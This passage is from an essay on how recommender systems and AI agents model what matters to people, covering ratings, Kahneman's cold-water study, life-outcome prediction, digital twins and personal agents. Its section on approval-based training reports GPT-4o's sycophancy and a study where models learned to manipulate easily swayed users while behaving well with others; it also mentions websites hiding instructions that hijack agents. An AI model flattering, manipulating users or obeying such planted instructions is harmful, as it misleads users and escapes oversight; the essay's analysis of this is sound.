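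This is a convincing defence of scores as introductions, but it works less well for people than for ropes. A climber knows at once whether the rope held, while Maya may not learn for months that Ruth leaves her son in front of the television. The defence also depends on somebody having hired Ruth before she had any ratings. The Couchsurfing result suggests that platforms might do better to stop asking for ratings once a family and a childminder have a regular arrangement, because by then they know more about each other than a score could show.

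### An adviser whom someone else pays

Maya also has to decide whether to trust the website. People can be needlessly suspicious of accurate recommenders, as they were of the one for jokes, but Maya has a better reason to be suspicious because the website makes its money from childminders.

Suppose a month of childcare costs £800. Ruth, who has bought a "featured" plan, pays the site 20 percent of that, and Joan pays 10 percent. Maya would book Ruth with probability 0.3 if the site put Ruth first, and Joan with probability 0.5 if it put Joan first. The site's expected income is £48 a month from recommending Ruth and £40 from recommending Joan, so it earns more by putting first the childminder Maya is less likely to book, without anyone lying or altering a rating.

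Baier doesn't think a profit motive rules out trust. A customer can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit and also trust him not to want his customers harmed, at least while those motives don't conflict. Her test for cases where they might conflict is that trust is morally sound only if it would survive each side knowing what the other is relying on. A husband who counts on his wife's fear of him fails the test, and so does a wife who counts on her husband not noticing what she hides.

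If the site charged every childminder the same commission, Maya could learn this and go on using it much as before. But if Ruth had paid for the top place, Maya would stop trusting the ranking once she found out, so a site that relies on her not knowing doesn't deserve her trust. An adviser paid by someone else can therefore deserve trust, but not if the arrangement depends on the customer being unaware of the payment. The same applies to a personal AI agent that earns a commission on what it books.

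Passing the test doesn't make the advice good, and a "sponsored" label may change little if people have stopped reading labels. Nguyen thinks many people already have this unquestioning attitude to Google Search, letting its ranking direct their attention almost as if it were part of their own thinking. This saves them a great deal of effort, but they also give up the checks that might reveal a change. Maya can't inspect a ranking formula the way a climber can inspect an old rope before using it again, and the company could alter the formula overnight.

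Charging Maya instead would remove the site's reason to favour Ruth, but a monthly subscription would create a new conflict, since the site would lose her as soon as she found someone good. A single fee, due only after three months with a childminder she is happy with, would match the site's interests to hers more closely. The site would then have to trust Maya to say honestly whether she was happy.

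## Whether data can say what an experience will be like

A childcare site that charges Maya only if she is happy after three months relies on her judgement of those months, which may differ from how they felt at the time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used "experienced utility" to mean how good or bad each moment feels as it happens, and "remembered utility" to mean how good or bad the whole experience seems afterwards. A rating differs from both because it reduces a memory to a number and depends on how the question is worded and who will see the answer.

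A recommender rarely has data on how an experience felt. At best it has ratings, and usually it has only records of behaviour, such as whether someone finished a film or booked the same hotel again.

### Ninety seconds in cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, showed how much people's memory of pain can differ from what they felt at the time. In one trial, 32 male students each held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for a further 30 seconds while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree, which made it slightly less painful. The students turned a dial throughout to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average rating was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it fell by 2.65 points during the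 extra 30 seconds.

The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 picked the longer one. Most also wrongly remembered it as less uncomfortable overall, even though it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. On average they judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, so they hadn't lost track of time.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by proposing that people judge an experience mainly by its worst and last moments. In an earlier study, people judged somebody else's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series contains more discomfort in total (19 rather than 15), but the average of its worst and last ratings is lower (6 rather than 8).

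The students' choices had a correlation of 0.80 with how uncomfortable they remembered each trial being, and only 0.16 with how long they thought it had lasted. If holidays work the same way, repeat bookings mostly reflect how people remember their trips. A travel site that bases its recommendations on those bookings could come to favour a dull week with a splendid last evening over a week that was pleasant throughout.

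Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the warming water. That seems right for cold water, but it is less clear for a holiday, which may last a week and be remembered for forty years. The study was small, although 24 of 37 people made the same choice in a repeat without the dial.

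A company that wanted to know how people felt during a week's holiday would have to ask them at the time. That is possible on holiday, but interrupting viewers every minute with a question would spoil most films.

### Asking a stranger who has been there

People choosing something new have no memory of it and usually try to imagine it. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and three colleagues (2009) tested whether people would do better to ask someone who had already tried it. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger rather than guessing yourself* describes the experiments. In one, women each went on a five-minute date with one of eight men, and 25 of them first predicted how much they would enjoy it. Some based their prediction on the man's profile and photograph, and others only on how much one other woman had enjoyed her date with him.

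The women who had only the stranger's report were about half as far off as those who had only the profile. Even so, 75 percent of the women thought the profile would have been the better guide. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a personality test put them in an unflattering category. Those who knew how one other student had felt were 63 percent less far off than those who had read descriptions of the categories.

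Daniel Gilbert argues that people imagining an event focus on the wrong details and overestimate how long their feelings will last. Someone who has been through the event can describe it without having to imagine it. Gilbert also thinks people's reactions differ less than they suppose, since nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and winning to losing.

This favours recommenders, because collaborative filtering can draw on thousands of reports from people with similar tastes, while the women had a single report from a stranger. The experiments also suggest that users may be wrong to reject such advice. Walsh and Ayton, in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (2009), found that other people's reports improved forecasts, but that participants gave them too little weight because they expected to feel differently. Participants did this regardless of how many reports they received.

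Women in the dating study generally enjoyed the dates more than they had expected, so a report of a pleasant date could have helped by giving them a better idea of five-minute dates in general, even if they learned little about the particular man. A stranger's report can also mislead someone with different tastes. Priya, who liked Finn best of the three men in the earlier example, would have expected a dreadful date with him if she had asked Rosa.

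Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that Gilbert accepts this limit but considers such cases rare. He predicts that if two random people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 percent. That may be true of lists that run from torture to falling in love, but recommenders usually choose between things that would rank close together. In the MovieLens study, people's own guesses about films were more accurate than predictions built from millions of other people's ratings.

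In a conversation with the philosopher Peter Singer (Singer, in *New Podcast Release*), Gilbert says other people's experience of "any event" is a better guide than imagination. His experiments covered events that lasted minutes and were unlikely to change what anyone cared about. But some of the choices people most want advice about can change them a great deal.

### Choosing to become a parent

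The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some of these choices rationally in the way they think they should. Her main example is having a first child, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The usual way to choose rationally is to estimate how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, then pick the option with the highest expected value.
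2. People deciding whether to have a child commonly ask how good it would be for them, which depends largely on what living as a parent would be like.
3. Nobody can know what some experiences are like before having them. A description won't tell anyone how durian tastes, and Paul thinks the same is true of being a parent.
4. Someone without children therefore can't work out how good being a parent would be by imagining it.
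5. Becoming a parent may also change what a person values, so that the career or freedom they now prize matters much less to them.
6. Their present preferences therefore can't settle the choice, because they may not keep those preferences.

Paul disputes the idea that careful people can decide whether to have children by picturing both lives and comparing them. She doesn't conclude that either choice is irrational.

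One objection to the third step is that people without children already know a good deal about parenthood, including the cost and the lack of sleep. Paul can reply that this knowledge isn't enough, because a parent's love for the child might outweigh all of these things, and nobody can tell beforehand how strong that love will be.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, thinks people can use statistics to estimate how good an experience will be, even when they can't imagine it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats uncertainty about how good an experience will be the same way as any other uncertainty. Brown cites him to support consulting the experiences of similar people.

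Suppose Nadia finds that 70 percent of parents like her value their life at 10, and 30 percent value it at −8. The expected value of having a child is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6. If she values a childless life at 4, having a child has a slightly higher expected value, and she can work this out without imagining what it would be like. But if only 65 percent of parents valued their life at 10 and the rest at −8, the expected value would be 3.7, and a childless life would rank higher.

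Pettigrew deals with changing values by giving weight to the person's present and future selves. Suppose Nadia now values life with a child at 2, and would go on valuing a childless life at 4. With equal weights, having a child scores 3.3, the average of 2 and 4.6, so she should stay childless. Having a child scores higher only if her future values get more than about 77 percent of the weight. This assumes that her present and future scores are on the same scale, a difficult assumption that Pettigrew discusses at length. Surveys of parents can help estimate the 4.6, but they can't determine how much weight Nadia should give the person she might become. A system serving Bob had the same problem in choosing between his old preferences and those of the conspiracy theorist.

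Paul has several objections to using statistics. One is the problem Hildebrandt raised of deciding which group's average to use. Another is that parents may report being happy because parenthood changed what they want. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy develop a version of this worry in *Transformative Treatments* (2018), arguing that even a randomised experiment is hard to interpret if the treatment turns people into something like a different population.

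Paul's deeper objection is that someone who lets statistics override her own point of view hasn't really made the choice herself. If Nadia had longed for children since she was young, it would be strange for her to give up the idea only because a survey lowered the figure from 4.6 to 3.7. Paul suggests that people choose partly based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

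The objection is strong against letting a formula decide but much weaker against considering the figures, because Nadia could consider them and still decide for herself. Wanting to discover what parenthood is like also seems a weak reason on its own to have a child, because the child will have to live with the result too.

### Predicting what will happen to someone

Pettigrew's approach is more useful if data about people like Nadia differ from data about everyone. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much can be learned about individual lives from detailed records. It concerned events and circumstances rather than how they felt, but it is still relevant because how a life feels depends partly on what happens in it.

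Matthew Salganik, who had earlier worked on the Music Lab experiment, helped organise a test of how well researchers could predict life outcomes. The study, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. They also saw how half the families were doing when the child was 15, and had to predict six outcomes for the rest. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams.

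They scored the entries the same way as the speed-dating models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for the child's school grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the child's perseverance, eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's job training. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

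In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) then interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide prediction error into "irreducible error" and "learning error". Suppose ten children look identical in the data, but five later have a grade average of 2 and five have an average of 4. The best prediction is 3 for all ten, which gives an average squared error of 1. This error is irreducible for that dataset because no algorithm can do better without more information about the children. If an algorithm predicts 2.5 instead, the average squared error rises to 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

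Asking more questions can reduce the irreducible error by telling the children apart, but it can also make learning harder. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be more possible combinations of answers than atoms in the universe, and the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from.

The interviews revealed circumstances missing from the data. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.06 for a girl the researchers call Bella, but she reported 1.50. Her father had died after the last survey used for the predictions. Charles, whose predicted average was 3.15, reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and often played video games instead. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

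Hennessey's case bears most directly on experience. At nine, she was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother ignored her when she needed help. The algorithm could not distinguish her answer from the same answer given by any other child. It predicted 2.71, but she reported 1.25.

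These stories are plausible explanations but not proof, since many children lose a parent without their grades falling sharply. Lundberg and colleagues also chose many of the children because the algorithm had predicted their grades badly, so the interviews can't show how common each cause is.

Predictions were also weak across a much larger set of outcomes than those six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Height and parents' marital status were fairly predictable, with scores of about 0.6, but the median for outcomes the teenagers reported themselves was only 0.01.

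Small samples could be part of the problem, since this analysis used only 2,121 families. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 contest with far more data, in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some models were trained on official records on about 4 million people, and others on a survey with known outcomes for only 987.

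The best survey model and the best records model identified similar shares of the people who had a child (66 and 64 percent), but 91 percent of the survey model's positive predictions were correct, compared with 55 percent of the records model's. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made the survey model's task easier, but it also did better when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. Much of its advantage came from a question about whether people intended to have children. For predicting who will have a child, asking a few people about their plans can therefore be more informative than detailed records on millions.

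Chance also limits these predictions, because two couples with the same plans and health may conceive months or years apart. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception, and estimated that even a model given everyone's intentions would make some mistakes. The best models were still much less accurate than that.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling lives unpredictable on such evidence, because nobody knows what future data and methods will make possible. The warning is fair, since the language model in the Dutch contest, which did slightly worse than the best older method, is now well out of date. But a better algorithm couldn't have predicted Bella's father's death from records that ended before he died, unless something in them pointed to it.

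These results mean that a forecast for "people like you" may differ little from the average for everyone. If so, Nadia should be wary of an app's prediction of how parenthood would suit her in particular. The average is still worth knowing, and she can use it in Pettigrew's calculation, which requires only the chances of different outcomes, not a confident prediction about one person.

### The experience machine

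A system that overcame all these problems could predict exactly how much a person would enjoy anything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt that enjoyment should be its goal. He imagined a machine that could give people whatever experiences they wanted. They could choose two years of experiences at a time, and would then float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were really writing a great novel or making a friend.

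Nozick thought people had good reasons to refuse. They want to do things, not just feel as though they are doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, they want contact with a world that other people haven't made up.

If he is right, a system that maximised measured enjoyment would still leave out something people care about. Suppose a platform writes birthday greetings in the names of Sam's friends, and Sam enjoys them as much as real ones. The system would not rank the real greetings higher, and might well rank the fake ones higher because they always arrive on time. Most people would think Sam had lost something even if he never found out that the greetings were fake.

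Later experiments give reason to be careful with this intuition. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine. 46 percent chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, 87 percent when told they were really prisoners, and 50 percent when told they were really rich artists in Monaco. If people cared only about reality, they should all have left, so some of the reluctance to plug in probably comes from attachment to the life they think they have.

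Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84 percent of people refused to plug into an experience machine much like Nozick's, but some gave reasons that the thought experiment is meant to rule out, such as the machine breaking down. Opinion was much more evenly divided when he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent time both inside and outside the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to plug into a machine, so the machine itself seems to put some people off.

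These results weaken the claim that almost everyone rejects a life of pleasant illusions. But about half of De Brigard's students chose to leave a life they had no complaint about, even though they knew nothing about the one they would get instead, so the results don't show that people care only about how life feels. People evidently differ in how much they value reality, and a system that recorded only enjoyment couldn't detect that difference.

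A platform could capture what matters to people in an experience if it also recorded facts about the world and asked people which ones they cared about. For instance, it has a record of whether Sam's friends wrote the greetings he receives. If Sam cares about that, the platform would have to show him the real greetings even when he would enjoy fake ones more.

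## Whether systems that use language understand what matters to people

A platform has to ask Sam to find out whether he cares who writes his birthday greetings. He might reply that he would rather hear from three friends who remembered than thirty who didn't. An ordinary ranking formula adds up numbers, so it can't use that answer. A language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can read, write and converse, can judge which greetings fit his answer.

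Letting people describe their preferences in words helps most with second-order desires, the desires people have about their own desires, which clicks don't show. A man who stays up watching chess videos can write "I love these, but not after eleven". If he adds that he gets up at six for work, a system can apply that reason to cases he didn't mention, such as holding back a gripping thriller on a Tuesday night or letting him watch chess late on a Friday.

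People can be wrong about their reasons, as they often are about their ideal partner, but they can at least read a written reason and correct it.

### From a sentence to a ranking

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, worked out how to add written requests to an ordinary ranking formula. The obvious method is to ask a language model how well each item fits the request, but on a platform with a billion posts that would take a billion model calls every time somebody typed a sentence. The team instead does the expensive judging in advance, on a sample, and trains a cheaper system to imitate it. For films, it works like this:

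1. One language model writes requests that viewers might make, from what someone fancies tonight to long-term aims such as personal growth.
2. Another language model scores randomly chosen films by how well they fit each request, which gives 220,000 examples.
3. The team uses the examples to train two models. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film's description. The training brings the dot product of the two lists close to the language model's score.
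4. The system computes every film's list ahead of time. When a user types a request, it computes one new list and takes its dot product with each film's.
5. It adds the result to the ranking formula as one more term, with its own weight.

This is the same calculation that matched Joe to *Titanic*, except that the user's numbers now come from a sentence. Because the calculation takes little compute, a request can also change which films become candidates, whereas the value sliders tested on X could only reorder posts that X had already picked.

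For its test with real users, the team ranked the films once by the user's past ratings and once by the request, then blended the two positions with a weight of 0.995 on the request. If the weights add up to 1, as they usually do, past ratings get only 0.005. They still matter because the catalogue holds about 87,000 films, so a film's two positions can be thousands of places apart. Films with lower scores rank higher. A film that comes 10th for the request and 2,000th for past ratings scores 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 2,000 = 19.95, so it ranks below one that comes 15th for the request and 100th for past ratings, which scores 15.4. Past ratings therefore mainly help to choose among films that fit the request about equally well.

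In a simulation, a language model played a user trying to turn their own recommendations into a stranger's. Filters for genre and decade got much of the way, and written requests cut the remaining distance by a further 30 to 45 percent. Then 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with the full system and eight with the filters alone:

| | Requests and filters | Filters only |
| --- | --- | --- |
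| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Control (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Films they had already seen | 5% | 15% |
| Films they marked as interesting | 16% | 14% |

The differences in effort and in films marked as interesting could easily be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the requests didn't reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest fall. The participants were also film enthusiasts, and nobody checked whether they later watched the films or were glad they had.

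One participant began with a detailed request, then deliberately made it vaguer because she didn't want to get exactly what she asked for. This partly answers Brown's worry that Ellie House would never have requested the sapphic playlist, because people can ask for surprises, though they can't say which surprise would matter.

A bigger limitation is that a language model produced the training scores and no user confirmed them. This hardly matters for "movies with a green ogre", which returned two *Shrek* films and then *Kung Fu Panda*. It matters more for a request like "films that will make me a better father", where the right answer depends on what kind of father the person wants to be.

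### Questions people hadn't thought of

Written requests also depend on people knowing what to write. Someone who asks for funny posts may not have considered how much sarcasm he can stand. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that this "articulation gap" is a main reason custom feeds haven't spread.

In one system, people answer a language model's questions about what their feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then what the posts should be like, for example in tone. After each answer, they rate how much that preference matters. The system then writes a description of the feed, discards posts that are clearly irrelevant to it and rates the rest.

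All 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. Some then did the interview, while the others read a short list of things to consider and wrote a second description. Everyone compared the two resulting feeds, which drew on up to 20,000 Bluesky posts.

Of the people who did the interview, 48 percent preferred the new feed and 29 percent preferred their original one. Among those who only read the list, 33 percent preferred the new feed and 28 percent the original, which is indistinguishable from no preference. Much of the benefit seems to come from answering questions, not just from having a second try. The questions were often simple. One participant wanted to know what was happening in "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. Another had asked for sports news and got a feed mostly about soccer, until the interviewer asked which sports.

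The interview also seems to have changed the people who did it. They rated the posts in their original feed lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that thinking about what they wanted made people more demanding. If so, the interviewer partly created the preferences it recorded, as Slovic's work on constructed preferences would predict. That isn't necessarily bad, but a company couldn't then claim that it had only recorded what people already wanted.

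More detail sometimes made feeds worse. Some people found the new feed repetitive, and a *Star Wars* fan got fewer *Star Wars* posts because other wishes had diluted the main one. The interviewer had no information about which posts existed, so it let people ask for posts that nobody had written.

### An agent that works for the reader

In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) propose that each person get recommendations from their own agent instead of from platforms. An agent here is a language model that can carry out a series of actions, such as searching websites. It would keep a description of the person's values, which they could read and edit, and a record of what it had already shown them. It would then collect material from across the web. Someone who checks X only because researchers post their papers there could get a digest of the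 papers instead.

Their argument starts by distinguishing revealed preferences from "considered" ones, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, a wider range of options and enough self-control. People can tell an agent that they want something nobody has offered them, or describe what they want for society, such as less hostile public debate. Clicks can't reveal either preference, because people can only click on what they are shown and no single post represents a less hostile debate.

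Lazar and colleagues add that such an agent wouldn't need records of what millions of other people clicked on, so platforms would have less reason to collect them and small firms could compete. These benefits are attractive, but collaborative filtering uses those records to find patterns that nobody has put into words. The best reply is a result they cite in which written profiles of users' tastes performed about as well as matrix factorisation.

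Lazar and colleagues admit there is no easy way around the effort of describing one's values. They also take seriously the objections that people would see less of what their friends enjoy if agents did everyone's reading, and that a malicious website could hide instructions that take over an agent with intimate information about its user. They think this isn't clearly worse than the present situation. That seems optimistic for an agent that can act, since a hijacked agent could empty a bank account, which is worse than an evening wasted on a bad feed.

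They also concede that no one had yet shown that language models could reliably model one person's values over time. Several research teams have since tested a similar ability.

### How well a model can stand in for one person

A digital twin is a language model meant to answer as a particular person would, using a great deal of information about them. The best-known ones come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), who have since rerun their tests with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society, and the participants also filled in surveys. The model then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, without access to those answers.

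| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
| --- | --- |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, politics and other demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always answer a question the same way twice, so 79.5 percent is a sensible benchmark. The best twins reached 92 percent of it, but giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75 percent without using any information about individuals. From that fairer starting point, the twins gained 13.5 of a possible 20.2 points, or about two-thirds, which is still impressive.

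The model did more than look up answers, since the interviews contained the answer to only about one question in ten. They gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably didn't have a supervisor at work.

The two-hour interviews about participants' lives revealed a good deal about what they would say, but didn't help to predict what they did with real money. Participants played games in which they made decisions such as how much to share with someone else or entrust to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28.

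Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test using digital twins, which were models given each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, about as low as one platform reported for its survey predictions. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for political moderates.

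The twins' answers were closer to those of the generic model, which had no personal information, than to the person's. Newer models may have partly fixed this, because Park and colleagues' best twins agreed with their person 73 percent of the time and with the generic model 64 percent. But Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.23. The choice of task probably matters more. In Park and colleagues' survey test, the twins predicted a person's attitudes partly from that person's other attitudes, while many of Peng and colleagues' studies asked for reactions to something new, which is more like recommending a film or a job.

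Digital twins also do badly when they are based only on what people post online. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave older models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and the models often guessed near-average scores for people who were far from average.

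### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Twins can be much better at predicting groups than individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer tea to coffee, and their twins also split 70 to 30, but each twin's answer is unrelated to its own person's preference. The twins predict the group's split exactly, but on average only 58 percent of them match their own person (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Guessing tea for everybody would be right 70 percent of the time.

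Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared people with their digital twins in 12 well-known experiments. In one, presenting the same options differently changed people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' choices by 0.94. But the twins barely predicted how individuals differed. Once the researchers removed the average effect, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003 in that experiment, and the median across all 12 was 0.028.

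The next test, predicting what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, was meant to be easier because knowing someone's party should help. GPT-5.4 did best, with a correlation of 0.22.

A company testing two versions of an advert may need to know only how the group responds, but a personal agent has to be right about one person. Its user therefore learns very little from evidence that digital twins reproduce the results of famous experiments.

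A system's predictions can correlate well with people's answers and still contain errors that matter. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate how little control they feel over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, while their digital twins' ratings are 3 and 5. The order is right, so a charity could use the twins' ratings to decide whom to contact first. But the ratings overstate how helpless both people feel, and an adviser who made that mistake could do harm.

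More people may soon have digital twins they didn't ask for. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), firms can build twins about as good as the published ones from customer data they already hold, such as loyalty scheme records and repeat survey responses.

### When the measure is approval

A company that trains a model to converse needs some measure of a good reply, and the easiest is whether the user liked it. Liking a reply is closer to endorsing it than clicking on something is, but it is still only a proxy for whether the reply was good.

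On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*. The new version flattered people, and users complained. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn it for free users by April 29.

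The ratings weren't the only change, and OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that they weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. A simple formula shows how that can happen:

reward = quality + w × approval

Suppose a user wants to put his savings into a bad business idea. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. If w is the weight on approval relative to quality, the honest reply has the higher total when w is below 1, and the flattering reply does when w is above 1, even though the quality scores are the same.

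According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in trials rated it well. Those ratings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the company had just trained the model to get good ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, for the same reason that retention is a better target than clicks, but people can stay loyal for years to someone who flatters them.

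In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to identify and manipulate the users who were easy to manipulate, even when these were only 2 percent of the total. They behaved well with everyone else, so a company that looked only at average ratings would not notice the manipulation.

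Flattery can also affect people's relationships. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and trusted the model more. These conversations would have counted as successes under a thumbs-up rating system, because people rate replies before they find out how the advice affects their relationships.

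### Personal agents in late 2026

Agents that act for people are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's Dots can shop, browse and send email through the accounts a user connects, without being asked each time. On December 2 they became available to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, in about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). These figures show demand, but they don't show whether the agents do what their users would want.

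OpenAI addresses that question in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which revises its public account of how its models should behave. It lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. The aim is to serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and a person's instructions are normally the best guide to what they value. That is a better aim than winning their approval. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight probably doesn't want one that lands at three in the morning, and an agent with that aim would check.

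An agent acting for someone has to recognise when that person's instructions don't settle a choice. Suppose a woman has said that she prefers trains to planes and low prices to high ones, but the plane is cheaper. She hasn't said which preference matters more. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to notice such gaps. An agent built on them might book the plane and tell her that it had followed her preferences. She would have trouble correcting the mistake because she might not realise that the agent had made a choice for her.

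Agents also still rely on proxies. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that they never observe a user's true preferences, and infer them from prompts, past behaviour and demographic information. The twin studies suggest that they may rely too heavily on demographic information.

In a survey of 289 people reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), participants often wanted an agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. This arrangement would limit the damage if the agent misunderstood what mattered to them. Participants who worried that automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less automation. This makes sense for a task like choosing a present for a friend, where making the effort is part of giving the gift.

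An agent that OpenAI or Meta runs also isn't the independent kind that Lazar and colleagues proposed. They wrote that agents could shift power from platforms to users, but warned that agents could equally give technology companies finer control over people's lives.

### Whether this counts as understanding

Lazar and colleagues set aside the question of "true" understanding and ask only what models can do. Some philosophers would say that what a system can do settles whether it understands. Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that having beliefs and desires just means being a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by attributing them to it. On a similar view of understanding, an agent understands Maya's values if it predicts, explains and responds well to them.

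People who hold this view would test a system in new situations. If Maya has talked only about childcare, they would check whether the agent can work out what she would want for her elderly father. They would also check whether she recognises its explanation of her choices, and whether it changes the right things when she corrects it. By this standard, present systems understand people partially and unevenly. They can infer many of a person's attitudes from a long interview, but they predict poorly how that person will react to something new.

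John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is the best-known argument that such success isn't enough. He imagines a man in a room who follows rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the messages. John Haugeland made a related point in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), writing that computers "don't give a damn". If he is right, a system can't understand Maya's fear of leaving her son with a stranger unless it can care how things turn out.

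Others would emphasise a shared life. If Brown's partner takes a new job after he advises her about it, he will have to live with the result too.

Each of these views calls for different evidence. Searle would want to know whether whatever produces the answers has the causal powers of a brain. A better conversation wouldn't persuade him, because his argument already assumes a perfect one. Someone who thinks understanding requires a stake would ask whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself. Those who emphasise a shared life would find part of what they are looking for in an agent with ten years of memories, but the relationship would still be one-sided if the agent had never depended on Maya for anything.

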